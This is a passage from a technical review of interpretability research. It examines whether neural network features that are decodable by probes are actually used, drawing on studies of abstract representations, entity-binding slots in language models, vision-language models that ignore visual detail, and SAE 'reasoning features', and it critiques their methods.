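To scramble the variables, the researchers first trained a network to turn the five numbers into a high-dimensional code in which only about 4% of units were active for any stimulus. The code kept the information, but readouts trained on one half of the stimuli did much worse on the other half, as in the separate-units layout.

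They then fed this code to a second network, which had to sort each stimulus into one of two categories on several tasks at once. Each task had its own randomly chosen flat boundary through the five-dimensional space, so a task might depend on a mixture of all five variables. After training, they examined the last layer before the output with two tests:

- They trained a linear classifier on a new categorisation, using stimuli from half of the space, and tested it on the other half. Chance was 50%.
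- They trained a linear regression to recover the values of the variables in one half and tested it on the other. They scored it by r², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

The regression is a stricter test because the network was trained only on which side of each boundary a stimulus fell, not on how far it was from the boundary.

With one task, the activations collapsed onto a single line and the readouts did badly. With eight tasks the classifier exceeded 90%, and with nine the regression exceeded 0.8. The researchers also made the training less tidy, which raised the number of tasks needed:

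| Training tasks | Tasks for classifier above 90% | Tasks for r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Categories of unequal size | 9 | 9 |
| Each example gives feedback on only one task | 11 | 14 |
| Each task applies to only half of the stimuli | 14 | 14 |

Johnston and Fusi explain the result with a simplified version of the network, in which training minimises

½ Σᵢ [sign(Aᵢ · x) − Wᵢ · r(x)]²

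x is the list of five variables, sign(Aᵢ · x) is the correct answer to task i (+1 or −1), r(x) is the activation in the last layer, and Wᵢ are the weights that read out the answer. The error falls as r(x) resembles the pattern of correct answers more closely. The answers to ten tasks vary in only about five independent ways because they all depend on the same five variables through flat boundaries. In general, this number is the smaller of the number of tasks and the number of variables. A layer that matches this pattern has little capacity for separate units for every combination.

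The explanation also predicts when the effect should fail. The researchers divided the space into boxes and assigned each box to a category at random, so that the answer to one task was little help in predicting the answer to another. Networks trained only on these "grid tasks" did not develop the abstract layout. Networks also trained on 15 ordinary tasks had a strongly abstract layout, even with more than 45 grid tasks.

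A further experiment passed pictures of chairs and simple shapes through a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. In that network's output, variables such as position and size did not have a transferable layout. Training further layers on several tasks produced one, with strong scores on the classifier test and moderately high scores on the regression. It's not surprising that an object recogniser lacks such a layout for position, since it has to give the same label wherever the object is. Still, a network can be good at recognition without representing every variable in a form that suits new tasks.

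This somewhat supports the idea, raised in connection with Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, that knowledge might be more widely available in a network trained on many tasks than it was in NETtalk. Extending the result to language models is a large step. The simulated tasks were all yes-or-no classifications, and the researchers built most of them around the same variables that they later tested for. The layout also did not fully emerge from some highly tangled inputs, for which even a readout trained on the whole space did poorly.

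### Recombining rules in people and networks

Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, applied a similar idea to rules. Their task combined one of four logic rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules, for 64 combinations. For example, a participant might have to check whether two stimuli were both red and answer by pressing a button with a particular finger.

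People practised four combinations that together covered all 12 rules. They scored 87.7% on those and 84.2% on new ones, where chance was 25%. The researchers used brain scans taken during the task to compute a parallelism score, the average cosine between arrows like those from red to blue above. Scores were reliably above chance in different regions for different kinds of rule, but the averages in those regions were modest, at 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.29 for motor rules.

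The researchers then trained small networks on simpler exercises and tested them on the full task without further training. A network with no preparation scored 23%, about chance. Networks trained on individual rules scored 32%, those trained on pairs of rules scored 71%, and those trained on both scored 92%. As training on both kinds of exercise progressed, parallelism and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.88.

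Ito and colleagues conclude that abstract representations directly helped the networks generalise. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because almost anything that improves during training will correlate with accuracy. The networks trained on both kinds of exercise also scored 21 points higher than those trained on pairs alone, although their parallelism was not significantly higher. Parallel layouts probably help, but something else must account for that gain. A direct test would alter only the layout.

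### Why invariance does not show reasoning use

One would expect even a network that only recognises things to learn invariant features, because they help with recognition. A model that has to caption both photographs and cartoons of Spider-Man benefits from treating them alike, and a model that has to continue text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages benefits from representing the bridge the same way in each.

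A network can also have a transferable layout without using it for anything new. The networks that Johnston and Fusi trained had such a layout, but they only classified the stimulus they had just received. The researchers added the readouts that passed the cross-condition test.

A feature can also be strongly active but contribute little to an answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They removed each active feature in turn to measure how much that feature favoured "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effects responded to a wish to be alone and to sadness. Excluding features that mark the start of the text, the second and third most active features responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone", and had much less effect. Similarly, SAE features that researchers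 label "reasoning features" because they are active on text that contains reasoning may contribute little to the model's own reasoning.

A model can share features across languages and still fail to use them well. According to Sawant and Krejčí, models make more errors outside English because they often split words in other languages into fragments, which produce a signal too weak to activate the right shared circuits reliably.

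The evidence for use in reasoning is strongest for the addition feature, because forcing it on changed the result of a calculation with specific numbers. For most of the other features, the evidence shows what activates them or which topics they promote. The Golden Gate Bridge feature could respond to the bridge in every language without being used when the model works out how to drive from San Francisco to Sausalito.

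## Information that is present but not used

Premise 2 holds only if computations beyond recognition read the feature. Before asking which computations do, researchers have to show that something later in the network reads it. A probe can't show this, because the researcher supplies the readout.

### Encoded, decodable and used

Activations encode a property if they vary with it. The property is decodable if a readout of a stated kind, usually a linear probe, can recover it from the activations. The network uses the information if changing it in the activations changes the network's behavior on some task.

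A network can use information that a linear probe misses. Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1, and the property of interest is whether they match. No weighted sum of the two values separates matching pairs from mismatched ones, but an MLP layer can compute whether they match and pass the result to later layers.

Information can also be perfectly decodable and have no effect. Suppose a network sorts photographs into dogs and cats, and its last hidden layer has two numbers, a₁ and a₂. Both are +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. The network computes

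score = 1 × a₁ + 0 × a₂

and answers "dog" if the score is positive. The table compares the network's answer with that of a probe trained on a₂ alone.

| Photograph and intervention | a₁ | a₂ | Network's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, nothing changed | +1 | +1 | dog | dog |
| Cat, nothing changed | −1 | −1 | cat | cat |
| Dog, a₂ changed to −1 | +1 | −1 | dog | cat |
| Dog, a₁ changed to −1 | −1 | +1 | cat | dog |

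The probe labels every unaltered photograph correctly, but changing the number it reads does not change the network's answer. A probe trained on both numbers wouldn't show that the network uses only one of them. It would typically weight them equally, because they predict the label equally well, while the network gives one a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.

A feature like a₂ can arise in a real network in many ways. An earlier layer may have computed it for a different task, or it may be a by-product of something else that varies with the label. If the network had a second output that predicted the animal's favourite food, that output might depend on a₂ and not a₁, so whether a feature is used depends on the task.

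A network can also use some information more than other information. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, changing a₂ for a dog would lower the score from 1 to 0.8 without changing the answer. A researcher would detect this effect by measuring scores but not by counting changed answers.

### Why strength is a poor guide

Even the most strongly represented feature in a layer may not affect the network's output. In the two-number example, if a₂ took the values +10 and −10, it would account for 99% of the variance in the layer and still have no influence on the answer.

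In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found the converse problem, in which a network depends on a feature that is barely visible in its activations. They trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. Each feature had its own output, so the two played equivalent roles once the networks had computed them. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

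The researchers measured a feature's strength as the share of variance in the activations that can be predicted from the feature's value alone. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the points fell into two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Someone looking only at this plot might conclude that the network had learned nothing else.

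Part of the difference came from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. A feature present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network's outputs were correct for both. Lampinen and colleagues saw similar biases in image networks and transformers, though some combinations of architecture and training method weakened or reversed them.

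Methods that look for large patterns in activations may favour features that were easy or common in training over features that matter equally to the output. An SAE, for example, reduces its reconstruction error more by capturing a direction with high variance than one with low variance, and the easy or common features may have higher variance.

### How a language model keeps track of characters

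*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found information in a language model that some of the model's computations use and others do not. The paper examines how models track which character in a text has which trait, an example of binding, or linking properties to the objects they belong to. The experiments mainly used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

The researchers first asked whether the activations at one token hold information about more than one character. They prepared 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Each character had one of 15 traits, such as patience or courage, and four sentences about the character implied the trait without naming it. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the full stop of each sentence, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

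An ordinary probe looks for one direction per trait. But a model might represent "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" in different directions, so Bogdan and Lindsey trained several probes together. For character e at token position t, the combined prediction is

P(trait) = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + … + α_K W_K h)

where h is the activation at that position, each W is one linear probe's weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The α values say how much each probe should count. They come from a separate small readout for each character, which the researchers trained at the same time. Nobody told the probes to specialise in current or previous characters.

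The probes specialised anyway. One predicted almost perfectly the trait of the character being described, and another predicted the trait of the character described just before. Accuracy across all characters and positions, including distant ones, rose from 29.7% with one probe to 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Two other models, one much smaller and one from a different company, showed similar gains.

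Bogdan and Lindsey call the two sets of directions the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The weights of the two probes had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model keeps its record of the previous character almost entirely separate from its record of the current one. The relationships between traits also differ, so two traits with similar weights in one slot don't necessarily have similar weights in the other.

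So far, this finding shows only that the information can be decoded. To find out what the model does with the prior-entity slot, the researchers gave it short lists of six characters with one trait each. One list included the lines "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." Here, Bob's tokens carry a copy of the information that the previous character was Alice and that she was tall. The researchers altered this copy and asked four kinds of question, with 200 trials each.

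#### Questions the copy affects

One question was "Who came after Alice?" The model could answer by searching for tokens that carry "the previous character was Alice", which would lead it to Bob. To test this, the researchers wrote a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that Alice came just before David. They copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the first. The words in these sentences were identical in both lists, so the patch changed only the information their tokens carried about the other characters. The patch made the model more likely to answer "David" and less likely to answer "Bob".

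An attention layer compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then collects values from the tokens whose keys match. Patching the keys had a larger effect than patching the values, which fits the proposed search, in which the copy helps the model find Bob's tokens.

Another question was whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Patching would not have been a fair test here. If the researchers had copied Bob's activations from a list with a conflict, they might have copied the model's conclusion that there was a conflict as well. They used steering instead. On the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they added

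0.1 × [v(uncool) − v(tall)]

where v(x) is the model's average activation on a trait word when the previous character has trait x. This removes some of the signal that the previous character was tall and adds a signal that the previous character was uncool. The model became more likely to report a conflict, and reversing the vector made it less likely to.

Steering the input to the MLP layers produced the effect, but steering keys and values did not. This makes sense because an MLP layer can compare two traits only if both are represented at the same position, and the prior-entity slot puts them there.

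In a comparison condition, the researchers steered Alice's own trait instead, and both the vector and its reverse made "yes" more likely. Testing only one direction would have looked like evidence that the model used the signal, but an effect that doesn't depend on direction more likely reflects general damage from the steering.

#### Questions the copy doesn't affect

In one of the other two questions, which were simpler, the list described Alice as funny and the model had to say whether anyone on it was tall. Patching in Alice's tokens from a list where she was tall made the model more likely to answer yes. Patching in Bob's tokens from that list had almost no effect, although they also carry the information that Alice is tall.

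In the other test, the model had to complete the sentence "The tall character is named". The researchers took activations from a list in which Alice and Carol had exchanged traits. Patching Alice's and Carol's tokens changed the answer, but patching the tokens of Bob and David, who follow them in the list, did not. In a further test, steering the prior-entity slot had no effect when the model recited the whole list.

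These null results are more convincing than most because the patch replaced the activations on Bob's entire sentence, so it carried over whatever his tokens held about Alice. A null result from steering could mean only that the chosen direction was wrong. The copy can also influence the model, since it does so when the question is about order.

Bogdan and Lindsey compare the effect to blindsight, while warning about anthropomorphism. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and can respond to objects they say they can't see. Similarly, the model reacts to the altered trait when it compares neighbours but not when it reports who has the trait.

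Working out an order and detecting a conflict both count as reasoning uses, because the question determines the operation. The prior-entity slot therefore satisfies premise 2 for these operations. It does badly on premise 3, because the model can't combine the slot's contents with any given question. For example, the model doesn't use the slot even to answer a question as simple as whether anyone is tall.

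The study also shows a problem with automated labels. A feature for "the previous character was tall" would be active on text about Bob, who may be short. A labelling system that used only the surrounding words could easily mislabel the feature.

### Two facts on one word

The model may ignore the copy simply because it doesn't need it. Alice's own tokens are still there, and attention can retrieve her trait from them directly. A stricter test would use a text in which one token has to hold two facts. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences of this kind:

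"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

When the model processes "Alice prepares", the word for what she prepares has not yet appeared. When it reaches "food", it has to connect that word both to Alice's preparing and to Bob's consuming. The researchers asked about all four connections in each of 100 such texts, and the model had to complete the answer immediately.

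Most people would find this task easy, but Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected by chance, and much larger open models regularly made mistakes. A model could score 75% by recording one connection for each object and guessing the other, so even that score would not be evidence of success.

Two control conditions suggest that the shared word causes the difficulty. Most models were nearly perfect on four separate sentences, beginning "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food". Models also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the names come last and each can hold its own connection to the food.

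Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest models in the study, answered most consistently. Their developers haven't released the weights, so Bogdan and Lindsey could only list possible explanations. The models might compress each pair, such as Alice and preparing, into a single vector, so that one token can hold more than one pair. They might use slots to keep the pairs separate. Or they might store one pair on "food" and the other on the full stop after it, which would avoid the problem without removing the limit on what a single token can do.

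A model that writes out its reasoning will often restate the sentence as several simple ones, each with its own tokens, which makes the problem easier. The limit therefore applies to what a model can do with the text in one pass, and applies less to what it can work out over several steps.

### Pictures passed to a language model

Vision-language models seem like an especially good place to look for unused information because they connect a recognition network to a language network. A vision encoder turns a picture into vectors. A small projection layer converts these into the language model's format, and the language model processes them together with the words of a question. The encoder may capture information that the language model never uses.

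Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports that this happens often. The study asked six open models questions about pictures, then blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and asked again. It measured the difference as

sensitivity = KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p′(w)]

where p(w) and p′(w) are the probabilities of next word w for the original and the blurred picture. The result is zero if blurring makes no difference. Depending on the model and the benchmark, sensitivity was below 0.05 for between 40% and 97% of questions. The models weren't ignoring pictures altogether. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of samples fell below that threshold, compared with about 42% when the blur was local.

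Zhang then took 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive and trained a linear probe on each model's vision encoder to tell blurred pictures from clean ones. The probes' accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.79. On the same pictures, blurring changed the models' most likely answer only 2% to 11% of the time. Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, getting a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. Zhang concludes that the encoder detects the change but the language model does not use it.

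The gap is much less impressive than it sounds. A probe that chooses between "blurred" and "clean" scores 0.5 by guessing, whereas a model that pays no attention to the picture changes its answer 0% of the time. Subtracting one from the other compares unlike quantities. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the calculation is

0.734 − 0.024 = 0.710

but a probe that had learned nothing would still give 0.5 − 0.024 = 0.476, or two-thirds of the reported gap. A fairer comparison would train a second two-way probe on the model's output probabilities, so that both scores had the same chance level.

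Zhang selected these pictures because blurring them barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's output, so this model was almost guaranteed to change its answer rarely. The results for the other five models, at 6% to 11%, are more informative, although the models tend to be insensitive to the same pictures. Probes also detected the blur less well in these pictures than in a comparison set to which Qwen3-VL-8B was sensitive, where they scored 0.86 to 0.91. Some of the insensitivity may therefore be because the blur changed these pictures less.

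A more basic problem is that the probe detects blur, and none of the questions were about blur. A model should still report an elephant when the picture is slightly blurred, and this invariance makes a recognition feature useful. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive and on none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. That supports Zhang's interpretation, but the model still got nearly 90% of the least sensitive fifth right. On a benchmark about visual details the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive.

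### When the unused information is the answer

The evidence would be stronger if a model's activations contained the correct answer to a question it got wrong. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaVA-OneVision 7B, another open vision-language model. One task showed the model a picture and asked which of two others had the same artistic style. The researchers also answered the question from the model's activations, by averaging the attention values for each picture inside the language model and choosing the option whose average was more similar to that of the first picture.

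The model answered 53.8% of the 234 style questions correctly, little better than guessing. On another 33.3%, the model was wrong but the right answer could be read from its activations. The reverse happened on only 6.0%, so reading the activations directly would have given the right answer on about 81% of the questions. In a similar task about which pictures look most alike, the model was right on 79.3% of the questions, and reading its activations would have raised that to about 91%.

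These comparisons are fairer than Zhang's because the model and the readout answer the same question and have the same chance level. Chance still inflates the 33.3%, since a readout that guessed at random would be right on about half of the model's errors, or 23% of all questions. The researchers also averaged and compared the values themselves. The model may hold all the information about style but have no computation that compares two pictures in this way, much as NETtalk separated vowels from consonants but couldn't count them.

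A rival explanation for visual mistakes is that the information never reaches the language model. *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the projection into the language model's format keeps what is easy to put into words and loses fine spatial detail, such as whether two lines cross. If two different pictures produce the same vectors after the projection, the language model cannot tell them apart, however much it reasons. The information would then be missing from the language model's input, even though a probe on the vision encoder could still find it.

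Zhang's probes can't distinguish between these explanations, because they were applied to the encoder, before the projection. Liu and colleagues probed the language model itself, so information about artistic style had clearly reached it. Their other tests suggest that both explanations hold. On all six tasks, the best attention values inside the language model carried more visual information than the vectors it received from the projection. But on three of the six, the original vision encoder, tested as it was before joint training with a language model, did better still.

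### Models that do use what they see

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, changed the visual information inside the language model, which is a more direct test of use. They gave four open models simple tasks, such as naming the colour of a marked object or saying which side of a picture has more dots. Each picture had a partner that differed in the feature that determined the answer and was otherwise closely matched. The researchers replaced the activations for one picture with those for its partner and measured

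m = score of the partner's answer − score of the original answer

The control used activations from an unrelated picture with the same answer as the original. In the early and middle layers, activations from the partner raised m more often than the control activations did, so the models do use this visual information when they answer.

At the last layer tested, the advantage was less consistent, although a probe could still read some of the correct answers there. This may be because the transformer's attention had already copied the information needed for the answer from the picture's positions to the words' positions. The information remaining at the picture's positions would then be like a₂, accurate but without any effect. Since the same visual information can be used at one layer but not at another, a probe's result can support a claim about use only when combined with an intervention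 at the same layer.

Xu and colleagues counted how often scores moved, but didn't measure how far they moved or whether the answer changed. For three of the four tasks, they had only 18 to 25 pairs of pictures per model. They also kept only pairs for which the model had answered both pictures correctly. A model can't do that without responding to the difference between the pictures, so their method selects cases in which the model uses the information. Zhang's method selects cases in which the model seems not to use it. The two studies are therefore compatible, but we can't tell from either how common each kind of case is.

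The models had much more trouble when one question required several judgments. On the individual tasks, their average scores ranged from 87% to 91%. When they had to say which side of a picture contained more red circles among partly hidden shapes, they averaged 58.6%, and guessing would give 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in combining the judgments. Accumulated errors may also contribute, since each picture had at least 16 shapes and the models identified a single hidden shape only about 78% of the time. But when the models could write out their reasoning first, the average rose to 75.5%. One model improved from 66.5% to 94%, so most of the necessary information must have been available to that model at least.

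### Comparing a model's answer with its own boxes

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, found a way to study use without access to a model's activations. They asked a model a question about a picture, and separately asked it to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. They then did the same with an edited version of the picture. Their measure is

use = P(the answer changes, given that the boxes change)

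If the model draws four boxes around a pig's legs in the original picture and five in the edited one, it has detected the extra leg. If it still answers "four" both times, it hasn't used that information in its answer.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the result depended on whether the edit contradicted common knowledge. The model's answers followed its boxes on 92.2% of pairs when the edit removed an object from the picture, but on 10.9% when the edit contradicted a familiar count, such as a pig's number of legs. Box counts could also differ by accident, but that rate was even lower, at 6.3%, among pairs with correct boxes.

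Here the information evidently survived the projection, because the same language model that answered that there were four legs also drew a box around the fifth. As with the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens, one operation had access to the information and another didn't use it.

The picture influenced Qwen3-VL-8B's answers through recognition of the animal, not through the number of legs in view. Seeing a pig prompted the model to give the usual number of legs for a pig. It gave the familiar count 75.9% of the time with the edited picture, but only 16.6% of the time without a picture. A more obvious test, which replaces the picture with a plain grey one and checks whether the answer changes, would have been misleading. The answer changed for 94.6% of these questions, which researchers might have taken as evidence that the model was using the number of legs in the picture.

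When Ding and colleagues put the model's own boxes before the question, its answers followed them on 60.9% of the pairs, up from 10.9%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the rate only to 13.6%. At a higher image resolution, putting the boxes first increased accuracy on the edited pictures from 8.1% to 29.8%. Like restating the sentence about Alice and Bob, putting the boxes first turns information the model holds in another form into text it can use when it answers.

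The improvement stops well short of 100% because unused information accounted for the smaller share of the errors. At the lower resolution, Qwen3-VL-8B drew the wrong boxes and answered the question incorrectly for 69.3% of the edited pictures. For another 26.5%, it drew the right boxes but still answered incorrectly. InternVL3.5-8B, the other main model in the study, rarely drew the right boxes for these pictures, and starting from the boxes didn't improve its accuracy.

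The boxes are also an imperfect record of what a model perceives. Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes drew a box where an object had been removed. When it answered directly at the higher resolution, it still correctly answered that the object was gone in 46.7% of these cases. When it had to start from its boxes, it was wrong every time. Its direct answers must have used information in the picture that the boxes left out.

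## Features that detect a thing and features that drive behaviour

Later layers may read a feature without using it in the way its label suggests. A feature that is active on sad passages might lead a model to write sad words, help it work out why a character left the room, or do neither. Premise 2 requires the network to use the same feature to detect a thing and to reason about it, so some effect on the output is not enough.

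### Three roles of a feature

A feature in a language model can detect a property of the input, promote certain output words, or carry a step of an inference by holding an intermediate result that a later computation uses. A researcher could test for each role with the question about the currency used before the euro, asked in English about a Spanish passage.

| Role | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
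| Detecting Spanish | Show the model passages in several languages | The feature is active on the Spanish ones |
| Promoting Spanish words | Strengthen the feature on a neutral English prompt | Spanish words become more likely |
| Carrying a step | Swap the feature for its French counterpart during the currency question | The answer changes from the peseta to the franc |

The last two roles can conflict. To answer in English about a Spanish passage, a model has to use the fact that the passage is Spanish without starting to write in Spanish. Representing that fact with a feature that strongly promotes Spanish words would make this harder, so keeping the two roles separate has some advantage.

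### "Primary" and "hair"

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the first two roles separately in two sizes of Gemma 2. They multiplied each SAE feature's direction by the model's final matrix, a technique called the logit lens, to list the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. They then gave each feature two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on its list of 20.
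- The output score measures how much more probable the best-ranked token on the list becomes when the researchers greatly strengthen the feature on the prompt "In my experience,".

One feature in an early layer is active on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

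The "primary" feature affected the output, but only by making the model continue the text as if that word had just appeared, so it was still being used for recognition.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features in every layer. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and some of those still behaved like detectors when steered. For example, steering one that was active on "contact" made the model write "lenses".

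Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. They might represent intermediate steps between input and output, but the low scores aren't evidence that they do. Both scores depend on the same list of tokens, so a feature for something that no single word expresses, such as "the previous character was tall", could score low whatever its role.

The difference between detecting a concept and producing it matters to anyone who steers a model with features chosen by what activates them. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues raised the score of SAE steering from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another by discarding features with low output scores. These gains are about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with lower scores published by AxBench's developers. Asking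 the model for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it.

### Do "reasoning features" detect reasoning?

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing a model's activations on worked solutions with its activations on other text, then labelling the features that differ most as "reasoning". But worked solutions contain more phrases like "wait" and "let me check", so a feature could separate the two kinds of text by responding to those phrases alone.

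Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features against three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity.** The feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It is not active on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
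- **Semantic invariance.** Its activation stays stable under paraphrases that keep the reasoning but change the wording.

The tests covered 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, set of worked solutions or method of ranking features. Each configuration had up to 100 candidate features that were more active on the solutions than on ordinary web text. The measure of this difference was Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

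#### Inserting a few words

For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of web text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, and kept the one with the largest effect. Inserting the tokens significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations, and of 43% to 96% in the other eight configurations.

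These percentages include effects as small as d = 0.2. Large effects (d ≥ 0.8) occurred for 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations, but for at most 8% in the Gemma 2 models. Individual words therefore explain much of what these features respond to in some models and much less in others.

#### Searching for counterexamples

The researchers then examined features that the inserted words had not activated. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated a feature and asked it to guess the pattern. Gemini then wrote passages that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that lacked the pattern. A passage counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original examples, and a paraphrase counted if activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

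None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations met all three criteria, nor did any in the other eight configurations. One of them was active on a solution that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and then subtracted 4 stickers from 7. It was inactive on a paraphrase with the same subtraction but no announced plan. It was also active on a passage about someone who "thoroughly" labelled cables and "accurately" connected a power supply. The feature seems to detect a way of narrating one's own actions.

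This is good evidence that a difference in activation does not justify the label "reasoning", but weaker evidence that no SAE feature detects reasoning. Some of the paraphrases removed more than the wording. One reads like a list of the ways machine learning helps healthcare, with little reasoning left to detect. A model given ten rounds of attempts might also find counterexamples for features whose labels are widely accepted. Running the same search on one of those, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would show how strict the test is.

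All three criteria also concern what activates a feature. A feature that met them would detect reasoning in text very well, but it might have no influence on how the model solves a problem. A feature for Spanish that the model uses for a step in the currency question would fail the first criterion, because it is also active on Spanish poems. The models in these tests were reading finished text, so the results provide little evidence about which features they use when they solve a problem themselves.

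Ma and colleagues tested effects on behaviour in a small steering experiment, strengthening three of the top candidate features, one at a time, in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with each feature strengthened in turn. On graduate-level science questions, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. The biggest fall, 24 percentage points, is large, although the paper's abstract calls the changes "minimal". The experiment had no comparison with random vectors of the same size, so it isn't clear whether the model needed normal levels of these particular features or whether any steering that strong would have damaged it.

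### Why a sparse autoencoder may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent the word "wait" better than the reasoning that comes with it. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as a recurring word, and a is its strength. The term b g covers everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random and spread evenly over n other directions, with total strength b.

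The SAE has to describe h with feature strengths z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the cue direction and the n other directions, all at right angles, and λ sets the penalty for using features. The best z is easy to find. Each component of h shrinks by λ/2, and any component smaller than λ/2 becomes zero.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, so the cut-off is 0.25. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared strength. The varied part starts with the same total strength, but that strength is divided among many directions. With 16 directions, the typical component is 1/√16 = 0.25, which equals the cut-off. With 64, it is 0.125, and most components disappear.

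The theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the varied part's squared strength that survives on average:

share ≤ √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

The value of u is 1 for 16 directions and 2 for 64. The limit is fairly loose, and an exact expression in the paper's proof gives lower figures.

| Part of the signal | Typical strength in each direction | Upper limit on share kept | Exact share kept |
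|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, 1 direction | 1 | – | 56% |
| Varied part, 16 directions | 0.25 | 48% | 15% |
| Varied part, 64 directions | 0.125 | 5% | 1% |

The result depends on the varied part having no structure. If many pieces of reasoning shared a direction, such as one for checking an earlier step, that direction would behave like the cue and the SAE could keep it. Real SAEs also have thousands of features and could use some of them for common combinations of directions. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it serves that purpose well. It describes one way an SAE could miss reasoning, but it can't show that reasoning has this form in a real model.

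Anything the SAE discards is still in the model's residual stream, where later layers can use it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features or represented nonlinearly, in which case a search for single features would miss it. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) concludes that reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model depends on many coordinated features and has no module of its own. Suppressing the model's most active SAE features disrupted the formatting of its answers and made its written reasoning longer and less informative, although general damage from the intervention might have much the same effects.

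### Directions that improve a model's answers

Other researchers report that reasoning features are real and useful. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that words associated with human reasoning mark particular moments in a model's internal reasoning, and they select SAE features that are active on such words. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) credits them with finding features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection, and calls this direct evidence about internal reasoning mechanisms.

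A method that starts from vocabulary is especially open to the objection that its features detect only vocabulary. When Ma and colleagues applied the insertion test to an SAE trained by Galichin's team, inserted words raised the activation of 77% of the candidate features from one set of solutions and 59% of those from the other. But Ma's team had chosen the candidates by its own method, so this was not a direct test of the features Galichin's team reported.

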